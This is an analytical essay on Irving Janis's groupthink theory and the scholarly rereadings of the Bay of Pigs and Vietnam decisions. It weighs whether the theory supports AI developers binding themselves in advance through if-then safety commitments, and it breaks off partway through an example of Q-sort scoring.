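# Groupthink under external threat: the evidence and what it means for advance commitments by AI developers

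## What Janis claimed and how it became an argument for binding AI developers in advance

Groupthink is a theory about why capable people sometimes make bad decisions together. The American psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in 1971 to explain a series of failures in US foreign policy, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure come to want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. In everyday speech, people now use the word for almost any foolish decision by a committee.

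Leaders of companies that build advanced AI have to decide whether to train a powerful model further and whether to release it, often with a rival close behind. If Janis was right about what pressure does to close-knit groups, these leaders have a reason to bind themselves to safety rules before the pressure comes, even if they are honest and intelligent.

### Where the theory came from

Janis studied groups under stress long before he studied presidents. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Groupthink* traces his interest to the American Soldier project, a large study of US troops in the Second World War, in which he looked at how extreme stress affects cohesion. Cohesion is whatever holds members in a group, and researchers have measured it as mutual liking, commitment to the task or shared identity.

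The idea came to Janis in a Yale seminar on the psychology of small groups, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*. He had been reading about the Bay of Pigs and wondered how President Kennedy and his advisers could have been "taken in by such a stupid, patchwork plan". He suggested to the seminar that the White House might have behaved like the ordinary groups he studied, whose members sought agreement most eagerly when they felt strong solidarity.

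In a 1971 magazine article, *Groupthink*, Janis described a mode of thinking in which concurrence-seeking, the drive for agreement, becomes so dominant in a cohesive group "that it tends to override realistic appraisal" of the alternatives. The journalist William H. Whyte had coined the word "groupthink" in 1952, but Janis wanted it to sound like the vocabulary of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and intended it to be derogatory.

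Janis followed with a book, *Victims of Groupthink*, in 1972. According to a review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), he compared four decisions that ended badly (Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean War into the North, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with two that he thought went well (the Marshall Plan for postwar Europe and the Cuban missile crisis), and drew his list of warning signs from the contrast. The second edition, in 1982, added the Watergate cover-up, which Janis came to regard as his best example. Later scholars have disputed his reading of several of these cases.

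### The chain from conditions to outcome

*Beyond Fiasco*, a critical review by Aldag and Fuller (1993), describes Janis's model as a causal sequence. Antecedent conditions lead to concurrence-seeking, which produces symptoms of groupthink. These lead to defects in the decision, which make success unlikely.

Five directors run a ferry company. In February they meet to decide when a second-hand ship should enter service.

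Janis sorted the antecedents, the conditions he said produce groupthink, into three kinds. One is cohesion, which the directors have because they founded the firm together and are old friends. Another is faults of structure and procedure, and the board has all four that Janis listed. It is *insulated* from experts and critics, since nobody from outside the boardroom attends. The managing director shows *directive leadership* by opening with the announcement that the ship must sail in May. The board has *no methodical procedure* for working through a choice, and its members are *alike in background and outlook*, all five having trained at the same shipping line.

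The remaining antecedent is a stressful situation, which for Janis could take two forms. One is high stress from an external threat, combined with little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. An external threat is a possible loss or defeat from outside the group, including harm to its reputation. Here, a rival will open on the same route in June, and nobody sees any answer except sailing first. The other form is a temporary drop in self-esteem, which Janis attributed to a recent failure (last summer's timetable collapsed), a task that seems too difficult (no director fully understands the engine reports), or a moral dilemma in which every option seems wrong (a delay would put the crew out of work, and haste might endanger passengers).

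Together these conditions are supposed to raise the directors' drive for agreement, or concurrence-seeking. *Groupthink Theory*, a review of the 1982 model, notes that in the model only the later symptoms and defects are observable consequences, so an investigator has to infer concurrence-seeking from them. Janis listed eight symptoms.

| Symptom | What Janis meant | In the ferry meeting |
|---|---|---|
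| Illusion of invulnerability | Shared overconfidence that leads members to take extreme risks | "We have never lost a season yet." |
| Collective rationalization | Joint explaining-away of warnings | The directors put the engineer's letter about a vibrating gearbox down to an engineer's usual caution |
| Belief in the group's morality | Certainty that the group is good, so that ethical questions go undiscussed | They are saving island jobs, and nobody raises the passengers' safety |
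| Stereotypes of outsiders | A view of opponents as wicked, weak or stupid | The rival's owners are amateurs who will be bankrupt by autumn |
| Pressure on dissenters | Members treat doubt as disloyalty | The finance director mentions the gearbox, and a colleague asks whose side she is on |
| Self-censorship | Members keep their misgivings to themselves | The operations director has the same worry and looks at his notes |
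| Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for consent | The managing director observes that everyone agrees |
| Self-appointed mindguards | A member shields the group from unwelcome information | The company secretary leaves the insurer's warning in her briefcase |

The symptoms then damage how the group decides. Janis's 1971 article listed six faults, and the later version of the model added a seventh, an incomplete survey of objectives. The directors commit all seven. They compare only May with July and never think of chartering another ship (an incomplete survey of alternatives). They do not settle whether they most want to keep the route, the cash or their reputation for safety (an incomplete survey of objectives). When the gearbox comes up, they do not reconsider May, their preferred choice, and they do not go back to July, which they rejected in the first ten minutes. Nobody calls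 the gearbox's manufacturer (poor information search). They read the encouraging half of the sea-trial report aloud and skip the rest (selective bias in handling information). They make no contingency plan for a breakdown in August.

The last link is probabilistic. The ship might run all summer without trouble, and a board that had done everything properly might still lose its route, so the outcome alone cannot establish or rule out groupthink.

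### How much Janis required

Janis treated moderate or high cohesion as necessary for groupthink but, as Aldag and Fuller stress, not sufficient. In his model, the structural faults and the stressful situation make groupthink likely in a group that is already cohesive. Janis wrote that he did not think all cohesive groups suffer from it, and that a group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry can probably make better decisions than any of its members could alone.

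Janis thought cohesion affects dissent in two opposing ways, which complicates any test of his theory. He accepted evidence that people who feel secure in a group are less likely to conform outwardly, because they have less fear of being punished for speaking up. Cohesion should therefore produce more dissent. But he thought it also leads members to adopt the group's norms as their own and lose the wish to disturb its unity, so that they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Most of the directors in the example would have talked themselves out of their doubts rather than kept quiet about them. Janis expected this inner pressure to grow with cohesion, and his theory holds only if it outweighs the freedom that security brings.

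Janis's 1971 article already described a crisis that puts everyone under intense stress as the condition that most endangers group decisions, but his 1972 model did not include external threat. It had four antecedents of groupthink: cohesion, insulation, a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures. Esser reports that Janis added three more in the 1982 edition. He drew two from Watergate, similarity of members' ideology and high stress from external threats, and also added low self-esteem, which he did not find in that case.

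In *Crucial Decisions* (1989), quoted in Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), Janis wrote that to diagnose groupthink, an investigator must find "practically all the symptoms", not just a few of the eight. The investigator must also find the antecedents and the decision defects.

Researchers disagree on how strictly to read the rest of the chain. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, distinguish three readings. On a strict reading, groupthink occurs only when every antecedent is present. On an additive reading, it grows stronger with each antecedent. On a liberal or particularistic reading, the result depends on which antecedents combine in a given situation. They judged the last reading the most consistent with the evidence, although it also predicts the least. Laboratory support for the model as a whole is weak.

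Some people use "groupthink" more loosely to mean seeking agreement too eagerly. Aldag accepts this usage as long as they recognize that the observation predates Janis and does not confirm his model. In 1932, Richard Schanck described how group members who privately disagree can each believe they are alone and stay silent. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed people going along with a majority that was plainly wrong. An argument that relies only on these findings can hold even if Janis's full model fails.

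### The parallel with defensive avoidance

Janis took the psychology behind the chain from work on individuals. In *Decision Making* (1977), he and Leon Mann contrasted the "cold" thinking people do about routine choices with the "hot" thinking they do about vital, emotional ones. Hot choices cause stress, and people sometimes cope through what Janis and Mann called defensive avoidance. They stop searching thoroughly for information, distort warnings, overlook or forget unwelcome facts, and invent reasons why all will be well. For example, a man who finds a lump in his neck may decide it is a swollen gland and cancel his doctor's appointment.

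Janis and Mann called groupthink "a collective pattern of defensive avoidance". Members of a group can reassure one another, whereas a man who avoids thinking about a lump he has found must reassure himself. Janis explained the symptoms as a mutual effort to maintain self-esteem and calm while members share responsibility for a vital decision. An illusion of invulnerability lowers anxiety about the risk, rationalizations make the risk look smaller, and belief in the group's morality prevents shame and guilt.

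The parallel also explains why Janis paired external threat with a lack of hope. In his scheme with Mann, a person under stress who still hopes to find a better option, and has time to look, tends to search carefully and weigh the options they find. Janis called this vigilant decision making and treated it as the opposite of groupthink. Avoidance sets in when the person gives up hope of finding anything better. A threat can therefore improve a group's thinking or harm it, and the theory predicts harm mainly where members already believe that the leader's plan is the only one available.

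### Safety frameworks and advance commitments

An advance commitment, or precommitment, is a rule that someone adopts before a decision arises, fixing what they will do if a stated condition is met. For example, a climber might resolve at base camp to turn back at two in the afternoon, however near the summit is, because they expect to judge badly at altitude.

AI developers have written rules of this kind into their safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities in a company's models to required safeguards or to a halt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the purpose of these policies as keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced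 models at an acceptable level. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, and the policies had informed binding regulation in the European Union, California and New York.

The core of these documents is the "if-then commitment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example: *if* a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, *then* the developer will strengthen its security, control how it deploys the model and monitor its use in real time.

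The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a real example of an advance commitment. A model reaches High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High threshold must have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before the company deploys it. A model at the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

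The Critical part of the clause has already come into play. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a new model, had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rule itself was in motion at the time. Two weeks earlier Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the threshold, and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models.)

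Like OpenAI, Anthropic has revised its rules. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than three years after the first version. A company's own rules bind it only weakly because the people who made them can usually change them, while a law, or a contract that someone else can enforce, binds it more strongly.

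### The argument in four premises

Writers who favor if-then commitments have mostly given reasons that have nothing to do with group psychology and would apply even to a company whose leaders argued freely with one another. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarizes the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky's argument that such commitments let companies prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether those risks are imminent, and that voluntary adoption could serve as a prototype for regulation. *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a commitment that depends on warning signs can be good even though people disagree about the dangers of AI.

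The groupthink argument adds a reason for binding AI developers in advance that concerns the leaders themselves. A brief search found no published version that names groupthink, so this version is reconstructed from Janis's model and the practice of if-then commitments. "Leadership team" here means the executives and directors who decide whether a company trains a model further or releases it.

1. Leadership teams at AI developers are cohesive, insulated and under external threat.
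2. Groups in that condition suppress dissent and overrate their chances of success.
3. This makes their decisions worse.
4. Rules fixed in advance prevent the harm.

If all four are true, AI developers should adopt such rules before the pressure arrives.

The first premise uses three of Janis's antecedents. It omits directive leadership and missing procedures, and it includes threat but not the loss of hope that Janis attached to it. It also extends the theory to a new setting, since Janis studied only government bodies and suggested that the symptoms "may appear" in business and industry. The second premise links the antecedents, through concurrence-seeking, to a few of the eight symptoms. Janis's 1989 standard requires nearly all of them before a case counts as groupthink, but the argument could hold with fewer if dissent and realism suffer anyway. The third premise links defects in the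 decision to worse results.

The fourth premise does not come from Janis. The nine remedies he recommended in 1971 change how a group talks. For example, the leader holds back a preference, outside experts challenge the members, someone plays devil's advocate, and the group holds a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. None of the nine remedies fixes the group's decision in advance. Janis was wary of prior commitments, and he counted loyalty to policies the group had already adopted, even when they were plainly working badly, among the key characteristics of groupthink. A defender of the fourth premise can reply that a safety rule differs from a war plan because it commits the group to stopping, and because the group adopts it while it can still think clearly. That reply depends on the people who write the rule being calmer than the people who later apply it, who may be the same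 people. It also depends on how much the rule leaves to be decided later. OpenAI's clause fixes the requirement for safeguards in advance, but the leadership team still decides, under pressure, whether the safeguards are good enough.

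## The Bay of Pigs and Vietnam: the founding cases reread

Janis developed the claim that close-knit groups under threat suppress dissent and overrate their chances from historical cases, chiefly the US decisions to invade Cuba in 1961 and to escalate the war in Vietnam between 1964 and 1967. He worked mostly from memoirs, journalism and the recollections of officials who had left government. The US government has since released many of the memos that the participants wrote at the time, and scholars who have re-examined the two cases disagree about how much of his account is correct.

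### Two decisions, as Janis told them

In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a secret Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) program to replace Fidel Castro's government in Cuba without visible American involvement. Washington saw Castro as a Soviet client who might spread communist subversion through Latin America, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. The program's budget grew from $4.4 million to $45 million by the time of the invasion, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that collects declassified records. John F. Kennedy inherited the plan in January 1961. On April 17 a brigade of Cuban exiles trained by the CIA in Guatemala landed at the Bay of Pigs. No general uprising followed, and Castro's forces defeated the brigade within three days.

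Much of Janis's evidence about Kennedy's advisers concerns Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff. Schlesinger set out his objections to the invasion in a memo to Kennedy and to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and then said little at the White House meetings. In his memoir he wrote that he "bitterly reproached" himself for his silence, which Janis took as a plain case of self-censorship. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help. Janis counted Robert Kennedy as a mindguard. He gave Rusk the same label because Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group: his deputy Chester Bowles, his intelligence chief Roger Hilsman, and Edward R. Murrow, who ran the US Information Agency.

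Janis wrote that Kennedy probably asked more skeptical questions than anyone else, but let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask whether others shared it. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke against the plan at Kennedy's invitation, and Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. When Kennedy asked those at the table for their votes at the most crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger. Schlesinger remembered a "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", although Kennedy, Rusk and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, held quite different assumptions about the plan. Janis added that the group underrated Castro's air force and army, and believed it could hide the American role even after news of the preparations leaked.

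The Vietnam case covers a series of decisions by President Lyndon Johnson, who began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965 and had raised the number of US troops in the South from about 23,000 to nearly half a million by the end of 1967. Janis studied the advisers who met with Johnson over lunch on Tuesdays. In the fall of 1964, some of them predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring the North to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if that failed, the answer was that four more weeks would do it. After resigning, Johnson's aide Bill Moyers recalled a shared confidence that "the other people would fold". Janis drew heavily on James Thomson, a historian who had served in the State Department and the White House and who said the group "domesticated" its doubters. A dissenter could stay as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and left the basic assumptions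 alone. Moyers was one of these doubters, and Johnson would greet him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

Janis had weaker evidence for the group's belief in its own morality. At the Tuesday lunches, members graded bombing targets on four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties. Janis suspected that this routine made them feel justified, but he admitted that the evidence was scant.

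### Kramer's reanalysis

Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, re-examined both cases using the declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that much of the new evidence does not support Janis's description. He argued that members' efforts to keep their group united mattered less than Janis thought, and that the two presidents' views of their options mattered more. Kennedy and Johnson judged those options mainly by their political consequences, and wanted above all to avoid unacceptable political losses and damage to their reputations. Kramer allowed that the decisions may have been seriously flawed, but he attributed the flaws to political psychology rather than small-group psychology.

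Choosing between Janis's and Kramer's accounts depends mainly on whether the dissent reached the president. If Janis is right, a president decides badly because his advisers hold back their doubts, and franker meetings would have led him to a better choice. On Kramer's account, the president could know about the doubts and go ahead anyway because stopping would make him look weak, so franker meetings might not have changed his decision.

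A good deal of the dissent over the Bay of Pigs did reach Kennedy. According to a National Security Archive chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, he wrote twice in early February to McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, asking whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba and to be told if they had not. The chronology also records that on February 8 Bundy told him the Defense Department and the CIA were enthusiastic, while the State Department took a "much cooler view" because it expected grave political consequences at the United Nations and in Latin America. In a memorandum of February 11, Schlesinger warned Kennedy that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the action, and that he would lose the good will his new administration had earned.

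These memos undercut Janis's claim that Kennedy's group failed to consider the worldwide revulsion it would face, since Schlesinger and Bundy had both warned the president of it in writing. Janis also wrote that no adviser questioned the CIA planners about their low opinion of Castro's strength. But the chronology also covers a February 7 meeting where officials discussed the chances of a popular uprising, whether the brigade could reach the mountains, and whether success would require US forces. Janis's point still holds in part, because the person who wrote up the meeting noted that nobody questioned the soundness of the plan itself.

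The fullest record of the advisers meeting together is General Gray's notes on the April 4 meeting, which the State Department printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, volume X (1997). Gray, who took part in the planning, recorded that Fulbright and Rusk opposed the plan and that McNamara and two State Department officials approved. This open disagreement is hard to reconcile with an illusion of unanimity. Kennedy said again that he would prefer to slip the exiles into Cuba in units of 200 to 250. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, answered that such small groups would alert Castro and that his forces would eliminate them one by one. This exchange looks much like the pattern Janis described, in which Kennedy raised a doubt and a CIA representative rebutted it. However, Gray wrote the notes on May 9, three weeks after the failure, when the participants had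 good reason to remember who had opposed the plan.

Schlesinger's memo of April 5, in the same volume, is better evidence because he wrote it before the landing. He begins by recalling that when Kennedy asked for his opinion after the previous day's meeting, he did not give "a properly ordered answer". So Kennedy did seek out the known doubter in private. Schlesinger then told him he opposed the landing because the United States would be blamed and Castro was presumably too strong for a single landing to topple.

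The same memo also supports Kramer on the politics. Schlesinger listed the drawbacks of abandoning the operation. It might look like a failure of nerve, it would raise Castro's prestige, and the government would have to disband and resettle the exiles waiting in Guatemala. These points weighed "very heavily" with him, and he concluded only that the risks of going ahead "slightly outweigh" those of stopping. Even a firm opponent, then, found the question close, mainly for reasons of reputation. Kennedy's own reasoning is harder to document, since a president can take a memo's arguments seriously without recording which one persuaded him.

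The best-known dissenter on Vietnam is George Ball, the undersecretary of state, who argued against escalation to Johnson in writing and in person in 1965. Thomson would answer that the group had domesticated Ball too, by treating him as its official devil's advocate. But Johnson heard the case against the war before he enlarged it, so it isn't obvious that he lacked information. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* quotes the biographer Robert Caro's judgment that Johnson "never fooled himself", and asks why he then led the country into what he knew was quicksand. The essay connects the war with the Great Society, Johnson's program of domestic reform, and so, like Kramer, looks for the answer in what Johnson stood to lose politically.

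### What the CIA knew

Documents released later shift some of the blame away from the advisers and the president. On November 15, 1960, two months before Kennedy took office, a CIA task force concluded that landing 1,500 to 3,000 men to seize a beach and an airstrip was "unachievable" unless the Pentagon joined in. Jack Pfeiffer, the CIA's official historian, recorded this conclusion in an internal history that scholars did not notice until 2005. The Miami Herald reported that Pfeiffer could not see how the idea had become achievable by the following March. The History News Network's *CIA document predicts failure of Bay of Pigs invasion* adds that historians do not know whether Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, mentioned the assessment when he briefed Kennedy on November 18.

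In 1961, after almost six months of interviews and reading, the CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, found that the operation depended on an assumption by Richard Bissell, who ran it, that the landing would set off an uprising against Castro. The agency had "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders. Kirkpatrick wrote that officials misled the White House into thinking success was still likely, when they should have told the president to halt the operation. The National Security Archive obtained his report in the late 1990s.

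Each of these witnesses had an interest to protect. Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal of Kirkpatrick's report. According to *Confessions of Allen Dulles*, an article about Dulles's unpublished papers, Dulles insisted that the planners never told Kennedy that a landing alone was likely to trigger massive uprisings. Hawkins, in a report of May 1961, blamed the failure on the administration's "political considerations", above all its cancellation of air strikes on the day of the landing. If Hawkins was right, a plan that might have worked failed in execution, and the fiasco is poor evidence about the quality of the discussions that came before it.

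A defender of Janis could accept much of this. Janis granted that the intelligence was faulty and complained that nobody cross-examined the people who supplied it. The CIA task force might even be a better example of groupthink than Kennedy's circle. Its members worked in secret on a single project for a year, and they carried on after writing that it could not succeed on its own. Bowles noticed something similar. His March 31 memo to Rusk, reprinted in part by Teaching American History in Maryland, a program for schoolteachers, describes "many able and dedicated people" as emotionally involved in the operation's success. But an agency can also push a doubtful project out of self-interest, or in the hope that the president will send American troops once the fighting has started. The released papers do not show which explanation is right.

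Kennedy's team did bind itself in advance on one point. The State Department volume records that on April 5 McNamara and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with the CIA's leaders on a condition for calling off the invasion. If American forces had to protect the exiles' ships from damage or capture, the operation would stop and the ships would go to another port. This was an if-then commitment much like those AI developers now write, but its trigger was the exposure of the American role, which Kennedy cared about most, and not the exiles' chances on the beach. A rule tied to those chances would have needed an honest estimate of them, and the people best placed to provide one were running the project.

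### Escalation and the fear of loss

In Janis's account, group members hold back their doubts to keep the peace. Raven (1998), in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, compared Kennedy's advisers with the circle around President Nixon that produced the Watergate scandal. He agreed that something went wrong in these groups but proposed a different mechanism. He suggested that both had a "runaway norm", in which members gained standing by outdoing one another in extreme action against an enemy, so the group's position kept getting more extreme.

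Raven's idea doesn't fit well with Rusk's and Fulbright's open opposition or with Kennedy's wish for a smaller landing. It does help explain an odd passage in Schlesinger's February memorandum. After arguing against an invasion, Schlesinger proposed a covert operation in Haiti that might lure Castro into sending a few boatloads of men there, so that the United States would appear to be responding to aggression. If he felt he had to offer an alternative act of aggression, he may have sensed the kind of norm Raven had in mind. Raven also pointed out that Nixon's group came close to getting away with Watergate. A group can therefore behave as badly as Janis feared and still succeed, and a group that succeeds is unlikely to become a case study of groupthink.

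Glen Whyte offered a different explanation in 1989, which he called prospect polarization. Aldag and Fuller describe it as combining pressure toward uniformity with two findings from other research. The first is about framing. People become willing to take risks when every option looks like a loss. Most people, for example, prefer an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000, although the gamble costs $3,200 on average. The second is group polarization, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. If each adviser sees abandonment as a sure loss and leans slightly toward the gamble, the group will tend to lean toward it more strongly.

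Papers from the time contain evidence that fits this explanation. Schlesinger listed the harms of stopping, and in a February 14 memo included in the A-Mark Foundation's chronology, Adolf Berle, who headed a task force on Latin America, passed on a CIA warning that dismantling the operation might set off "explosions in three or four countries". But Schlesinger also described the same choice as a gain when he called the removal of Castro "highly beneficial". Unless analysts use documents written before the outcome to establish whether decision-makers saw a choice in terms of gains or losses, almost any failed gamble will look like an attempt to escape a loss.

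Whyte later attributed such groups' carelessness and appetite for risk largely to overconfidence in what the group can accomplish together (*Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model*, 1998). This overconfidence may also encourage negative framing and organizational faults. Together these factors produce a strong drive to agree on an option that will probably fail. In Whyte's account, groups still seek concurrence, but cohesion is no longer the starting point.

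Whyte's and Kramer's explanations both give some support to advance commitments, for a reason Janis did not offer. Kennedy took over an operation already under way, with a trained brigade, and stopping it became more embarrassing every week. Bowles urged Rusk not to go ahead "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop", and Schlesinger hesitated to do something the government would not do "if we were starting fresh". Leaders who adopt a rule for stopping before they have invested money and prestige lose less when they stop. The rule works less well if breaking it later would hurt them less than obeying it.

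### Replies in defense of groupthink

Esser, reviewing the research in the same year as Kramer, still listed both decisions among ten confirmed cases of groupthink. Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who systematically coded ten crises, also classified both as groupthink. Textbooks still do so. The college text *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making*, from CNM, teaches that few people at the top gave Johnson the information he needed to make unbiased decisions.

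Turner and Pratkanis, who defend the groupthink theory, counted Kramer among the model's reformers. They took him to have shown that a motive such as keeping political power can produce groupthink in government. This interpretation is generous to the theory, since Kramer concluded that the groupthink hypothesis overstates the influence of small-group dynamics.

Janis never denied that written dissent existed, and he described Schlesinger's memo himself. He objected that doubts people held in private did not get a proper hearing in the meetings. The released papers do little to undermine that criticism, but they weaken the inference that silence in the meetings produced the decision.

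The two cases also weaken Janis's view that members of a cohesive group keep quiet because they come to believe in the plan. According to Esser, Clark McCauley reread Janis's cases and found that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam were the two in which members went along in public without being persuaded. This is encouraging for anyone designing safeguards, because people who still have doubts can raise them through a private channel. Schlesinger, who had stayed silent, did so the next day, though it did not change the decision.

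### Choosing failures and finding symptoms

A flaw in how Janis selected his cases underlies the dispute over these two. He began with decisions he knew had ended badly and searched the record for signs of poor group process. Aldag and Fuller argue that this makes the signs easy to find. They cite a 1986 experiment by Guzzo, Wagner and colleagues as evidence that people who learn that an outcome was bad infer that the process was bad too. Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, describe the same tendency in research on work groups. Knowing how well a group did can activate raters' own theories about good and bad groups, leading them to misjudge how the group behaved.

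Suppose two historians read the same record of the meeting at which the ferry directors took ten minutes to settle on a May sailing. The one who knows that the ship ran safely all summer sees a decisive board that trusted its managing director, while the one who knows that the gearbox failed in August with passengers aboard sees an illusion of unanimity.

A second difficulty is what Aldag and Fuller call illusory correlation. Suppose a historian could examine 100 major decisions by one government, and advisers had withheld some of their doubts in 80 of them, regardless of how the decisions turned out.

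| | Ended badly | Ended well |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers kept doubts to themselves | 16 | 64 |
| Advisers spoke freely | 4 | 16 |

Someone who studies only the failures finds silence in 16 out of 20 and may conclude that silence causes failure. But silence is just as common among the successes, at four in five, so in this example it makes no difference. Aldag notes that in popular usage, "groupthink" means whatever group processes came before a poor outcome; by that definition, every failed group decision confirms the theory.

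Janis did look at successes, and one of his comparisons is better than his critics allow. Nearly the same people who approved the Bay of Pigs landing handled the Cuban missile crisis the following year, after Kennedy had changed the way they worked. Keeping the members nearly constant strengthens the comparison, but many other things had changed. Kennedy had just been publicly humiliated and had reason to distrust confident briefings, and the danger was now nuclear war. Janis also chose both of his success cases knowing how they had turned out, and he used them to draw up his list of warning signs, so they cannot also test it.

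Janis also relied heavily on Schlesinger in the Bay of Pigs case, using his experience or testimony under five of the eight symptoms: belief in the group's morality, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, the illusion of unanimity, and mindguards. This makes one well-placed witness's account look like evidence of a widespread pattern. Hensley and Griffin's 1986 study of a disputed building project at Kent State University used stricter rules, which Esser sets out. It required at least two examples for each symptom, did not count one example toward two symptoms, and dropped evidence that another source contradicted. No one seems to have applied those rules to the Bay of Pigs.

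A fair historical test would choose decisions without regard to how they turned out, for instance every occasion in a given period when a president considered using force. Without being told the outcome, coders would rate the process by rules fixed in advance, using only papers written before it was known. Schlesinger's memo of April 5 would qualify, but Gray's notes of May 9 and most memoirs would not. The sample would need decisions made in calm conditions as well as under threat. According to Aldag and Fuller, McCauley found high cohesion and high external threat in all eight decisions he reread, including the successes, so these cases cannot show that either condition does harm.

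The test would also have to score rival explanations against the same papers. Janis came to favor a procedure in which an investigator lists every causal sequence that could have produced the result and looks for traces of each, but in 1993 Aldag and Fuller could find no groupthink study that had used it. For the Bay of Pigs, the rival explanations would have to include fear of political loss, the CIA's misleading estimates and disorganization. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* blames both Cuba and Vietnam on Kennedy's decision to dismantle Eisenhower's formal staff system. That explanation resembles the lack of methodical procedure in Janis's theory, but it doesn't require a close-knit group. Some of these explanations would leave different evidence. Doubts should have failed to reach Kennedy if the drive for unity was decisive, whereas he should have heard them and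 gone ahead anyway if he feared a political loss.

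## Ten foreign-policy decisions scored by coders

No one has run quite that test, but several psychologists and political scientists have done part of it. They score a set of decisions, including the Bay of Pigs and the Marshall Plan, by the same written rules, so anyone can check whether a claim such as "threat makes groups suppress dissent" holds across cases.

### Speeches as data

In 1979 the American psychologist Philip Tetlock ran an early test of three predictions drawn from Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Leaders caught in groupthink should talk about the issues more simplistically, because they have rationalized the difficulties away. They should also praise their own side more and disparage their opponents more. Tetlock analyzed what the leading participants said in public about five decisions from Janis's first book, leaving out Pearl Harbor. Janis had blamed three of the five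 on groupthink and admired the other two.

Two of the three predictions held. According to Aldag and Fuller, leaders in the groupthink cases took a simpler view of policy and made more positive references to the United States and its allies, but they did not make significantly more negative references to the Communist states. Tetlock thought his findings "converge impressively" with Janis's. He attributed the missing third result to his use of public statements, which may not reflect differences in how leaders see an enemy.

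If speeches are a poor guide to what leaders thought of their enemies, they may be just as poor a guide to what leaders thought of themselves. A president who has sent troops to war has to defend the decision, and simple, patriotic language does that whether or not his advisers argued freely in private. Supporters of the Marshall Plan, an aid program, had a different case to make to the public. Tetlock's result fits groupthink, but it also fits the ordinary difference between how leaders defend a war and how they defend an aid program.

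### Sorting statements about a group

In *Assessing political group dynamics*, Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) used books and articles about how each decision came about instead of speeches. Esser calls theirs the most comprehensive and rigorous study of historical cases. They used the Q-sort, in which a coder reads an account of a decision and sorts a fixed set of statements about group behavior into piles, from least to most characteristic of the group as the account's author portrays it. Each pile must hold a set number of statements, so the coder cannot rate them all as typical. Peterson, Owens and Martorana (1999) introduced a later 100-item version for organizations in *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research*.

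A small example with nine invented statements shows how the scoring works. The piles are scored from −2 (least characteristic) to +2 (most characteristic). The "ideal" column shows how a researcher might sort the statements for a group that behaved just as Janis described. The other two columns show how a coder might sort them after reading two imaginary books about the ferry directors, one by a critic of the company and one by an admirer.

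| Statement | Ideal groupthink | Critic's book | Admirer's book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members assume that everyone agrees | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| The leader states a preference early | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Members explain warnings away | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Members work long hours | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| The group meets often | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The group keeps good minutes | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Members consult outsiders | −1 | −1 | −2 |
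| The group prepares for failure | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Members challenge one another | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns agree. Every column holds the same nine numbers in a different order. They average zero and their squares add up to 12, so the correlation is the sum of the products of the paired scores, divided by 12:

r = Σxy / 12

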